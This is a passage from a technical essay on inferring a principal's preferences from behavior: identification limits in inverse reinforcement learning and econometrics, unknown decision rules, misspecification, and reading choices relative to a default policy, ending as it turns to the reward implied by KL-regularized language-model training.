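Keeping the laptop is also the default option. If Lena had never replaced one, her log odds would be infinite and the formula would give no finite reward. If we assume instead that she always takes the best action, a record with no replacements fits any replacement cost of at least 0.9*c*. It also fits total indifference, as any list of purchases does. Her occasional departures from the default reduce a region of possible rewards to a line, though observing more of them never reduces the line to a point.

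### The same result in econometrics

Economists had reached this conclusion earlier, in models they call *dynamic discrete choice*. A founding example is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, a problem much like Lena's. Rust stated in 1994 that such models are in general not identified, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what the analyst has to supply: the distribution of the random shocks, the discount factor, and the present and future utility of one reference action. Given these assumptions, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the data, but different assumptions give different utilities that fit equally well.

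The discount factor is on the list because choices alone don't reveal whether someone thinks ahead. Magnac and Thesmar cite a 1993 proof by Manski that any forward-looking decision-maker is observationally equivalent to one who ignores the future. The equivalent decision-maker's reward is σ log π(*a*|*s*), which scores each action by how often the principal takes it. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that the principal ignores the future.

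Some comparisons can still be identified. Magnac and Thesmar show that, given the discount factor and the distribution of shocks, the data determine the difference in value between two plans. One plan takes some action now and the reference action next time, the other takes the reference action both times, and both continue optimally from there. If keeping is the reference action, Lena's two plans are to replace her laptop now and keep the new one next year, or to keep her current one in both years. Either way she ends up with an old laptop. The difference in value is −1.39 for indifferent Lena and −10.39 + 9 = −1.39 for keen Lena. So an agent could learn that a new laptop isn't quite worth its price to her when it stays new for only a year, without learning how much she values the laptop or the money.

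### Choosing one reward from the many

To get a single answer, economists often assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, usually 0. Kang shows why this is enough. If the anchor's reward is 0, its worth is the discounted value of where it leads. By the Luce rule, its worth is also *v*(*s*) + σ log π(anchor|*s*). Setting the two equal gives *n* linear equations for the *n* unknown values. These equations have exactly one solution, which determines the other rewards. If keeping is Lena's anchor, the solution gives new and old laptops equal value, so the method returns indifferent Lena's rewards regardless of the real Lena's preferences.

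Kang describes the anchor as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because the model can still represent any preferences. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even when the model fits behavior perfectly, and predictions about new conditions may fail. Lena's case favors Rawat and Rust. A single choice among hotels requires the analyst to fix only one number, but here the analyst must fix one in every state. Setting the reward for keeping the laptop to 0 in both states rules out the possibility that she enjoys a new laptop, even though the model can still reproduce any policy in the environment where the analyst observed it.

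Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced, uses a different restriction. It tries to learn a reward that depends only on the state, not on the action. Applied to Lena, this restriction gives *c* = −1.54, which would mean that replacing a laptop costs her nothing and that she regrets doing it. Kang lists three further conditions that the method needs: deterministic transitions, states that are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training that reaches its exact optimum. If any of the four conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. A state-only reward may be reasonable for a robot that has to reach a goal, but it poorly suits someone who has to pay for what she chooses.

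Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares criterion to select one reward from those compatible with the observed behavior. They acknowledge that this picks a representative and does not remove the ambiguity. The criterion gives statisticians a well-defined quantity to estimate, but no reason for an agent to believe that the selected reward is what its principal wants.

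Outside information is a better basis for choosing. If we knew that replacing the laptop costs Lena 10.39 points, *c* would have to be 10. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, use information of this kind to check a model of American farmland in which owners decide whether to plant crops. Scott had estimated the model in 2013 by setting some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. The resale price of a field measures the value of owning it in its present state, which can't be determined from the owners' actions alone. When the three economists added resale prices to the data, they rejected the assumption that those switching costs were zero. Using prices this way requires further assumptions about how the land market works.

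### Which predictions survive

An agent may not need the true reward if every reward that fits the observed behavior leads to the same prediction. Two rewards fit the same policy exactly when they differ by *v*(*s*) − γ × (average of *v* over the next states), for some assignment of numbers *v* to states. Such a difference has no effect on behavior as long as the effects of actions and the discount factor stay the same. We can test whether a prediction still holds under new conditions by checking whether the difference keeps this form.

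The table gives the probability that Lena keeps an old laptop after various changes, assuming her preferences and noise level stay the same.

| Change | Indifferent Lena | Keen Lena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Replacing costs 1 point less | 60% | 60% |
| Replacing costs 10 percent less | 78% | 59% |
| New laptops stay new for good | 80% | less than 1% |

A subsidy of 1 point adds the same amount to both rewards, so the difference between them doesn't change and the predictions agree. But a discount of 10 percent saves indifferent Lena 0.14 points and keen Lena 1.04, and we can't tell from the record which saving applies. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the same problem in the simplest version of the bus example, where an engine is either new or old and replacement costs rise by 10 percent.

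Economists have general conditions for checking whether every reward function compatible with the observed behavior gives the same prediction about a change, and these cover almost any change they might study. Adding an amount fixed in advance to any of the rewards leads to the same prediction under every compatible reward function. So does removing an action, unless that also removes some of the states. Percentage changes in rewards lead to a single prediction only under restrictive conditions. Giving one group of people another group's preferences generally does not lead to a single prediction, and neither does changing where actions lead. Assuming a particular formula for the reward gives a single prediction for more changes, but those predictions are only as good as the formula.

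In the farmland model, the response of planting to a lasting change in crop returns was identified, and the version with Scott's restrictions gave the same answer as the version with resale prices. The response to a rise in replanting costs, such as a fertilizer tax might cause, was not identified, and the two versions predicted responses in opposite directions. The economists also simulated firms entering and leaving a market. If the analyst wrongly sets the fixed costs of operating to zero, the model overestimates both the cost of entering and the money a firm recovers when it leaves. A subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs then appears to make firms enter and leave repeatedly. Setting the recovered money to zero instead can give the predicted effect the wrong sign.

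Predicting what people will do is also easier than predicting how well off they will be. Suppose every reward in Lena's table doubled while the noise stayed the same. Both Lenas would keep the laptop 94 percent of the time. But keen Lena's lifetime value, starting with a new laptop, would rise by about 8.4 points, while indifferent Lena's would fall by about 1.6, because the only change for her is that replacing costs more. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that, in general, identifying behavior under new conditions is necessary but not sufficient for identifying welfare.

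A prediction that isn't identified may still have useful bounds. After the 10 percent discount, Lena's log odds of keeping the laptop are 1.25 − 0.09*c*. If we could establish only that *c* lies between 0 and 10, we would know that she keeps it between 59 and 78 percent of the time. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show how to calculate such intervals for dynamic models in general and how to allow for sampling error.

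### Why a reward that fits can give bad advice

The last row of Lena's table shows the most serious failure. Suppose a manufacturer starts selling laptops that stay as good as new. An agent that has concluded that Lena is indifferent to new laptops would advise her to keep her old one, because under that reward function a new one is worth nothing to her. If she is keen, a single payment of 10.39 would have brought her 10 points a year from then on. The agent reproduced her behavior perfectly while laptops still aged, because one year of enjoyment was worth slightly less than the cost.

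This seems to conflict with a well-known result about *potential shaping*. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues considered adding a bonus to the reward at each step, equal to γ times a number attached to the next state minus the number attached to the current one. Over a whole sequence of steps the bonuses cancel, except for a starting term that no action can affect, so the best policy stays the same in every environment. Keen Lena's reward is indifferent Lena's reward plus a bonus of this kind: 10 points for starting the year with a new laptop, minus 9 for starting the next year with one.

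The conflict disappears once we specify when Lena loses the 9 points. If she loses them whenever she will have a new laptop next year, including one she kept, the cancellation still works after laptops stop aging, and she still keeps her laptop 80 percent of the time. If she loses them only when she pays for a replacement, she doesn't lose them by keeping a new laptop, and the cancellation fails. We can't distinguish these cases from her original record, because in those years she could have a new laptop the next January only by buying one. The formula for the reward averages over the next states, using their probabilities in the old environment.

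Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" robot to move, then disabled two of its legs. A version trained by an imitation method, whose learned score depended on how the original body moved, failed completely. With the reward learned by Fu and colleagues' own method, the ant developed a new crawling gait. This is good evidence that separating reward from environment can work when the goal depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust also warn that a self-driving car could perform well in the city where it learned its reward but fail on rural roads, where traffic behaves differently.

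### Where the two fields stand

In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust conclude that economics and machine learning now use nearly the same mathematics for this problem but for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of untried policies, so they worry about identification. Computer scientists mostly want a machine that can do what an expert does, and have concentrated on scale. The largest published application Rawat and Rust found is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. They attribute the success of a smaller study, of taxi routes in Shanghai, partly to the fact that a given turn always leads to the same road, and partly to the study's aim of matching the routes drivers took rather than predicting their behavior under new conditions.

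Statistical methods are improving too, though they address a different problem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The error in each direction is scaled by how much that direction affects the fit to the demonstrations. A change in the weights that leaves behavior the same adds nothing to this error, so reducing it faster doesn't help an agent tell the two Lenas apart.

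In the survey's most encouraging examples, researchers checked their identifying assumptions against behavior under changed conditions. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied readers of serialized fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. They assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of 0 from then on, which is easier to defend than most anchors because the reader has left the story for good. Rawat and Rust report that this model and an earlier one by Todd and Wolpin (2006) were each estimated on a control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group in a field experiment would change its behavior. Experiments can also supply the missing information directly. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

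## When the principal's way of deciding is also unknown

Cao and colleagues need only two environments because they already know how the principal turns a reward into choices. We have likewise assumed that the traveler books the best hotel or follows the Luce rule, and that Lena plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.9. According to Rawat and Rust, economists and computer scientists infer preferences by assuming that people choose rationally. But people forget things, give in to temptation and press "confirm" without looking. An agent that doesn't know how its principal decides has to infer both the reward and the decision rule from a single record of behavior.

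### Splitting behavior into a rule and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's decision rule as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The rule includes all the person's biases and limits as well as their good sense. They suppose an observer knows exactly what the person's policy is in every state, and ask which pairs of rule and reward would produce it.

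Their first theorem is that every reward belongs to such a pair, because for any policy there is a rule that returns that policy whatever reward it receives. The identified set therefore contains every possible reward unless we restrict the rule.

One such rule under overlap is "copy the default." If the traveler follows it, booking B is compatible with any *w* from 0 to 1, and also with hating quiet hotels. The agent could test this rule by changing its default to C. If the traveler still booked B, they would not be copying the default. But the rule "book B whenever it is on the list" would still fit, and that rule is also compatible with any reward. By the theorem, some such rule will survive every test.

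Any behavior also has an anti-rational explanation. Imagine a second traveler who dislikes quiet and nearness exactly as much as the first one likes them, and who always books the hotel they like least. Both travelers book B, and they would also agree on any other list. Selling out B distinguished a weight of 0.3 from one of 0.7, but it can't distinguish these two travelers. An agent that believed the anti-rational explanation would try to please the traveler by looking for the noisiest and most remote hotel in the city.

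This ambiguity is worse than the one between the two Lenas, which different environments can resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann note that when the decision rule is unknown, watching someone do many tasks may not help. Acting cautiously doesn't protect the agent either. They cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that for any policy, some reward makes the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

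### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a pair's decision rule to its reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a programmer who has the policy can build some absurd pairs with only a line or two of extra code. One combines a rule that always returns this policy with a reward of 0 for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else, and has them choose the action with the largest immediate reward. A third gives a reward of -1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and has them choose the action with the smallest immediate reward.

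A sensible explanation would have to include much more, such as which biases the person has and how strong they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a full account would also explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that any explanation we would accept is therefore far from the simplest, but they present this as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

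The anti-rational pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. A programmer can turn a sensible pair into its opposite just by adding two minus signs. This doesn't quite make the two pairs equally probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of ten bits would favor one pair by about a thousand to one. But which program is shorter can depend on the programming language. We could choose a language that favors the sensible pair, but the advantage would then come from our choice of language rather than from simplicity.

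A preference for simple explanations helps even less when the traveler's choices match the agent's default. The agent already has a description of its default policy, so it needs only a few more symbols to write "copy the default". It needs many more to describe what the traveler wants from a hotel and how they compare hotels. An agent looking for the shortest explanation would therefore tend to conclude that the traveler is copying the default, in which case the match is no evidence of what the traveler wants.

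An agent uses a reward to decide what to do for someone, so two rewards that predict the person's behavior equally well can lead to very different actions. A commenter on the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a coffee drinker who may want coffee, or may want to drink less of it but can't wake up without it. If the decision rule is strange enough, the same behavior also fits someone who really wants heroin and is making a mistake by never trying it. In physics, by contrast, it may not matter if two theories always make the same predictions. The post describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts, and we could use either theory to calculate an orbit.

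### What could rule out the absurd explanations

The theorem is hard to dispute, but we can reject the premise that an agent should consider every conceivable decision rule. People don't consider them all when they judge one another, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and cannot be learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a few of them might be enough for an agent to infer the rest from data.

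The agent might learn from psychology how travelers tend to decide. Suppose studies find that a fraction *q* of travelers always copy the default and the rest always book the best hotel, and that *w* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 whichever rule a traveler follows. If a traveler matches the default, B, the probability that *w* lies between 0.25 and 0.75 rises from 50 percent to 1/(1 + *q*). That is 91 percent if *q* is 0.1 but only 67 percent if *q* is 0.5. A hundred more matches from this traveler would not change either figure, and the agent has to get *q* from some other source. Psychologists measuring *q* would also need assumptions, because they can't call a choice a mistake without some idea of what the person wanted. They could use tasks in which the goal is hard to dispute, such as choosing between 5 dollars and 10.

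We could also assume that many people use the same rule but want different things. If ten travelers see the same list and the same default but book different hotels, they can't all be following one rule that ignores what they want. If all ten book the default, this argument doesn't apply. Neither case rules out the anti-rational explanation, since we can reverse all ten rewards along with the shared rule. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

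An agent can also assume that one person's reward stays the same while their attention changes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses this assumption to combine an initial set of demonstrations with a later, targeted set. The method fits one reward to both sets but lets the person's attention to each feature differ between them. If someone neglected a feature at first and took care over it later, the robot can attribute the difference to attention. This relies on the exclusion restriction that targeting a feature doesn't change how much the person cares about it.

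Learning how someone reached a decision might reveal what they wanted. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. We could tell from her decision procedure whether she was trying to win, but only if we knew which parts of it represented the cards, Bob's behavior and her chance of winning. That is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program with clearly named variables.

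### Inferring preferences along with mistakes

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) replaces the set of all conceivable rules with a small family based on psychology. People in its model may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They may also discount the future *hyperbolically*, dividing the value of an outcome *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1, someone prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, because the 110 is worth only 55 today. The same person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, but will switch when day 30 arrives. The model distinguishes "Naive" people, who don't expect this switch, from "Sophisticated" people, who do.

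Everyone in the model follows the Luce rule, given these beliefs and discounts. The program starts by treating all values of the person's utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise within certain ranges as equally likely. It then calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each combination of values, and updates the probabilities of the combinations by Bayes' rule.

In one scenario, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. If she always follows through on her plans, this route makes little sense, because a closer branch of the donut store was open. The program infers that Alice either chooses very noisily or is Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donuts, since she headed for it, but not by enough to resist temptation. Beth avoids the donut store by taking a longer route to the cafe, as a Sophisticated person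 would.

The researchers then asked people to interpret the same behavior. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the person knew the neighborhood and had gone to the cafe before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program gave the highest scores to the same three explanations as the people did.

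The third experiment showed 50 people someone who went to the donut store twice and to the cafe once, by the longer route. The program gave a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the human judges thought so. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because one is a degree of confidence and the other is a share of people, and a split of 27 to 23 could easily have arisen by chance. The experiment still shows that many people don't assume that the most frequent choice is the preferred one. A version of the program without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts.

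Nobody could check these answers against what Alice wanted, because she was fictional. The experiments show that the program and the judges make similar assumptions about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann say an agent needs assumptions of this kind, so matching human judgment is a real achievement. But the judges could share a mistake, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human inference as a priority.

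Other researchers have modeled different departures from rationality. Krishnamurthy describes a test for people who pay attention only when it is worth the effort, which gives a set of possible utilities and attention costs. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider cases where a doctor's decision looks poor only because the record omits something the doctor saw. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal.

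The principal may also still be learning what they like, as when someone tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, show that what an observer can learn depends on how the principal learns. If the observer knows only that the principal's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, the observer can learn which option is best. Treating the principal's latest choice as their favorite works almost as well as the principal's own choices do. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the principal values the other options. If the principal instead follows the Luce rule with a known noise level, and their estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, the observer can recover those values, apart from a constant, from how often the principal chooses each option.

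### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be complete, so we need to know how much harm a small mistake in the model can do. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes are safe under the standard rules. If the observer assumes that the principal always acts optimally, no departure from that rule is safe. If the observer instead assumes the Luce rule, the inferred reward will have the right optimal policies as long as the principal takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. But for the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the noise level.

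*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Assuming the wrong noise level only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. But if the demonstrator has slightly misunderstood the goal of the task, the inferred reward will be biased, and more demonstrations won't remove the bias.

Defaults can easily break the condition that the principal takes the best action most often, as they did for the principal who accepted 60 percent of the agent's preselected options.

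In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate ask how large the errors can be. They use a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, the standard methods can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

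For example, suppose Lena's discount factor is 0.9 but the agent assumes 0.89, and the agent has learned from another source that a new laptop is worth *c* points a year to her. From her behavior, the agent infers that a replacement costs her 1.39 + 0.89*c*, when the true cost is 1.39 + 0.9*c*. The error is a tenth of a point if *c* is 10 and 2 points if *c* is 200. In the second case, an agent that then corrected the discount factor but kept the inferred cost would advise Lena to buy a new laptop every January, although each purchase would leave her slightly worse off. The error can be arbitrarily large because Lena's record puts no limit on *c*.

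But this disaster requires a coincidence. With *c* at 200, Lena would have to value new laptops enormously, and their cost would have to cancel almost all of that value. This is unlikely under most reasonable priors. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that in their worst-case analysis a single pair of rewards can defeat a guarantee, and that restricting the possible rewards may help. They show that the standard methods have no guarantee, but not how often the errors are large.

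They also consider small errors in the observed policy. A traveler who chooses A over C 50.1 percent of the time and one who does so 49.9 percent of the time have opposite preferences, but an observer could easily confuse them. Considering only rewards above a certain size doesn't exclude everyone who is almost indifferent or restore the guarantee, because a reward can be large in ways that don't affect behavior, as keen Lena's was.

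Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They too prove a negative result: for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a demonstrator very close to the assumed model whose true reward is far from the inferred one. But the construction changes the demonstrator's behavior at exactly the actions in the data, which they think is unlikely to happen in practice. Under two further assumptions, they prove that

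average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*m*) × (average divergence between the true and assumed policies)

The number *m* measures how sharply the log probability of an action curves as the reward changes. If *m* is greater than 0 and only one reward fits the data best, improving the model of human behavior steadily lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. In simulations with several biases, and in an experiment with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

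Larger errors in the model can make the inferred reward much less accurate. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumed the Luce rule. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made the reward easier to infer. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they can't see another one farther away. An observer who assumes they saw both concludes that the nearby reward is worth at least nearly as much as the farther one.

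Overlap can violate both of Hong and colleagues' assumptions. The two Lenas show that more than one reward can fit the data equally well. And if a principal copies the default, the reward doesn't affect the probability of any action, so *m* is 0 and the formula gives no limit on the error. An agent can also misjudge which options a principal considered, for example by assuming that the traveler compared three hotels when they had looked only at B. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which mistakes of this kind were sometimes catastrophic.

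## Demonstrations that match what the AI would have done anyway

An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by including the default in its model of how the principal chooses. The Luce rule leaves the default out because it makes the odds between two options depend only on their utilities. But if departing from the default takes attention or effort, the agent should infer preferences from how the principal's behavior differs from the default.

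Say Ines orders lunch for her team every Friday. An AI agent suggests a meal, and she can accept it or order something else. With no information about her, the agent would suggest pizza with probability 0.7, sushi with 0.2 and curry with 0.1. These probabilities are its default policy, *p*₀.

### A cost for departing from the default

To put a price on departures, we need a measure of how far Ines's long-run pattern of orders, *p*, is from *p*₀. The usual choice is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

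KL(*p*, *p*₀) = the sum, over all actions *a*, of *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*))

The divergence is 0 when the two patterns are the same and positive otherwise. If Ines orders pizza half the time, sushi 40 percent of the time and curry 10 percent, the divergence is 0.11. The divergence is infinite if she ever orders something the default policy never would.

Suppose Ines chooses *p* to maximize

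(average utility of her orders) − *b* × KL(*p*, *p*₀)

where *b* is the cost of each unit of divergence. To find the best pattern, define

*p*\*(*a*) = *p*₀(*a*) exp(*u*(*a*)/*b*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this definition for *u*(*a*) and substitute the result into what Ines is maximizing, the expression simplifies to *b* log *Z* − *b* × KL(*p*, *p*\*). The first term doesn't depend on what she orders. The second is never positive, and it reaches 0 only when *p* equals *p*\*. So *p*\* is her best pattern, and each option's probability is proportional to its default probability times exp(*u*(*a*)/*b*).

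An observer can run this backward. For any two options *a* and *a*′,

*u*(*a*) − *u*(*a*′) = *b* × [log(*p*(*a*)/*p*(*a*′)) − log(*p*₀(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*′))]

The utility gap is *b* times the difference between Ines's log odds and the default's log odds. When the default policy gives every option the same probability, its log odds are 0 and the formula reduces to the Luce rule, with *b* as the noise level.

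The table compares the two readings of two possible records, with *b* and the noise level both set to 1.

| Orders (pizza, sushi, curry) | Reading | Sushi minus pizza | Curry minus pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Plain logit | −1.25 | −1.95 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Relative to the default | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | Plain logit | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | Relative to the default | 1.03 | 0.34 |

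In the first record, Ines's orders match the default exactly. Under the plain logit reading, this implies a strong preference for pizza, while under the reading relative to the default, it implies that she doesn't care what she orders. In the second record, pizza is still her most frequent order, but she orders it less often than the default would and sushi twice as often, so the reading relative to the default makes sushi her favorite and pizza her least favorite. An agent choosing her lunch next Friday would order pizza under the plain logit reading and sushi under the reading relative to the default.

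### What the observer has to know

The formula needs three inputs that Ines's orders don't supply.

One is *b*. The orders reveal only the ratio of utility to *b*, much as Luce-rule choices reveal only the ratio of utility to noise. This matters most when behavior is close to the default. If Ines orders pizza 68 percent of the time, sushi 22 percent and curry 10 percent, she prefers sushi to pizza by 0.12*b*. She hardly cares if *b* = 1, but if *b* = 20 the gap is about 2.5, which means she would be much happier with sushi but finds it very hard to depart from the suggestions. As *b* grows without limit, anyone's orders approach the default, whatever they want.

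Another is the default *p*₀ itself. For any utilities we assign to the three meals, a default proportional to *p*(*a*) exp(−*u*(*a*)/*b*) explains Ines's orders perfectly. So an observer who doesn't know the default can't rule out any utility function, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in a much smaller family of decision rules. Partial knowledge of the default helps, because an error in its log odds produces an error *b* times as large in the inferred utility gap. If the suggestions Ines actually saw were 60 percent pizza, 30 percent sushi and 10 percent curry, her preference for sushi in the second record would be 0.47, not 1.03, and no number of further orders would correct the mistake.

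The observer also has to know whose default it is. The *p*₀ in the formula is whatever pulls on Ines's choices. That could be the agent's suggestions, but it could also be her own habit or the order of the menu. If she decides before she opens the app, the agent's default policy has no effect on her, and subtracting it would erase a genuine love of pizza just because the agent expected it. (If the agent places some of the orders itself, the record isn't purely hers, and neither reading applies as it stands.)

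If *p*₀ gives one option probability 1, as the agent's default policy does for hotel B, choosing any other option carries an infinite penalty. The formula then reduces to copying the default, whatever the utility function is.

### When a match is evidence

A match can still be evidence about the principal's preferences. In the hotel example, booking B ruled out extreme weights because a traveler with an extreme weight would have booked something else. We can measure the strength of such evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. By Bayes' rule, we multiply our prior odds between the hypotheses by this ratio to get our posterior odds.

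Suppose that *b* = 1 and that Ines is either indifferent, so that she orders in the default proportions, or a sushi fan who orders pizza, sushi and curry in the proportions 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A single pizza order is weak evidence for indifference, favoring it by only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4 to 1. But if she places forty orders that match the default exactly, with 28 pizzas, 8 sushis and 4 curries, the ratios multiply to about 48 to 1, which is strong evidence against a preference for sushi of this size.

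Such evidence accumulates faster the more visibly the preference would have changed her behavior. If Ines is indifferent, each order adds on average KL(*p*₀, *p*) to the log of the likelihood ratio, where *p* is the pattern the rival hypothesis predicts. For the sushi fan, this is 0.097, so about 31 orders would give odds of 20 to 1. For the milder preference that predicts 68 percent pizza and 22 percent sushi, reaching those odds would take about 2,400 orders, or 47 years at one order every Friday.

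Strong dislikes are much easier to rule out. If pizza were worth 5 less to Ines than either alternative, perhaps because half her team can't eat it, she would order it only 1.5 percent of the time. One pizza order therefore counts against this hypothesis by about 45 to 1. This depends on departures from the default carrying only a small penalty. With *b* = 10, she would still order pizza 59 percent of the time, and the ratio would be only 1.2 to 1. It also depends on the default giving the alternatives enough probability. With *b* = 1 and a default of 99 percent pizza, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1.

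An agent that sees its principal accept the expected option once can often conclude that they don't hate it, but rarely that they love it. A single match is much weaker evidence of liking because no hypothesis can give pizza a probability above 1. If an indifferent principal would order pizza with probability 0.7, one pizza order can favor another hypothesis over indifference by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43 to 1.

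Twenty pizza orders in a row would be evidence that Ines likes pizza, even though each order matches the agent's most likely suggestion, because the default policy would have produced some sushi and curry. The sequence is about 1,250 times as likely from someone who always wants pizza as from someone indifferent. If the app had instead repeated a standing pizza order until Ines changed it, the relevant default would have been pizza with probability 1, and the sequence would have been no evidence that she likes it.

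The origin of the default can matter even more than its probabilities. Imagine that all principals always order their favorite food, which is pizza for 70 percent of them, sushi for 20 percent and curry for 10 percent. An agent that has learned these proportions might suggest pizza 70 percent of the time, but its suggestions don't influence anyone. A single pizza order then shows that pizza is the principal's favorite. What the order reveals depends on whether the default predicted the choice or helped to cause it, even if the default probability is 0.7 in both cases.

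### Inattention and drift

Economists and engineers arrived at the same formula for different reasons, and their versions of *p*₀ are not the same.

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2011) considers a person who can study the options before choosing but loses some utility for each unit of information acquired. The person's best strategy produces ordinary logit choices if the options look equivalent beforehand; otherwise, prior knowledge also affects the choice. The result has the same form as Ines's formula, where *b* is the utility lost per unit of information and *p*₀(*a*) is the person's average probability of choosing *a* across all the situations they thought they might face.

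This *p*₀ belongs to the principal, and it already includes the tastes they know they have. If Ines learned years ago that pizza always suits her team best, she has no reason to look at anything else, so her *p*₀ is pizza with probability 1. Her orders match it perfectly, even though she isn't indifferent between meals. When her *p*₀ gives several meals positive probability, a match on a particular Friday means that those meals were equally good that day. An observer who wants to know her lasting tastes would also have to look at *p*₀ and the beliefs behind it.

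Emanuel Todorov's work on control theory, which began to appear in 2006, starts from a system's *passive dynamics*, the way it moves when nobody steers it, like a boat drifting on a current. The controller is penalized for being in bad states and for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the steered and passive motion. Under the best policy, the probability of each next state is proportional to its passive probability times an exponential of that state's value. If the boat goes where the current would have taken it, either the places it could have reached next were about equally valuable or the penalty for steering was too high.

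The values in Todorov's formula include everything that follows a choice, so in problems with many steps the ambiguity between the two Lenas remains. Suppose Lena's default *p*₀ is to keep her laptop 80 percent of the time, which is also how often she actually keeps it. If we read her behavior relative to that default, we infer that keeping and replacing are worth the same to her. If a new laptop gives her *c* points a year, replacing one must then take away 0.9*c* points, rather than 1.39 + 0.9*c*. The formula removes the constant 1.39, but *c* can still be any number.

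### The reward implied by a trained model

We have to guess *p*₀ and *b* for people, but engineers choose both when they train a language model. They usually train it first on a large body of text and then on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the engineers fit a reward to the comparisons. They train the model to maximize this reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a *reference model*, normally the model before this stage. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind for which the learned reward is accurate, and it preserves variety.

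This is the problem Ines solved, with the reference model as *p*₀ and β as *b*, so the best policy has the same form. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around to express the reward through the policy:

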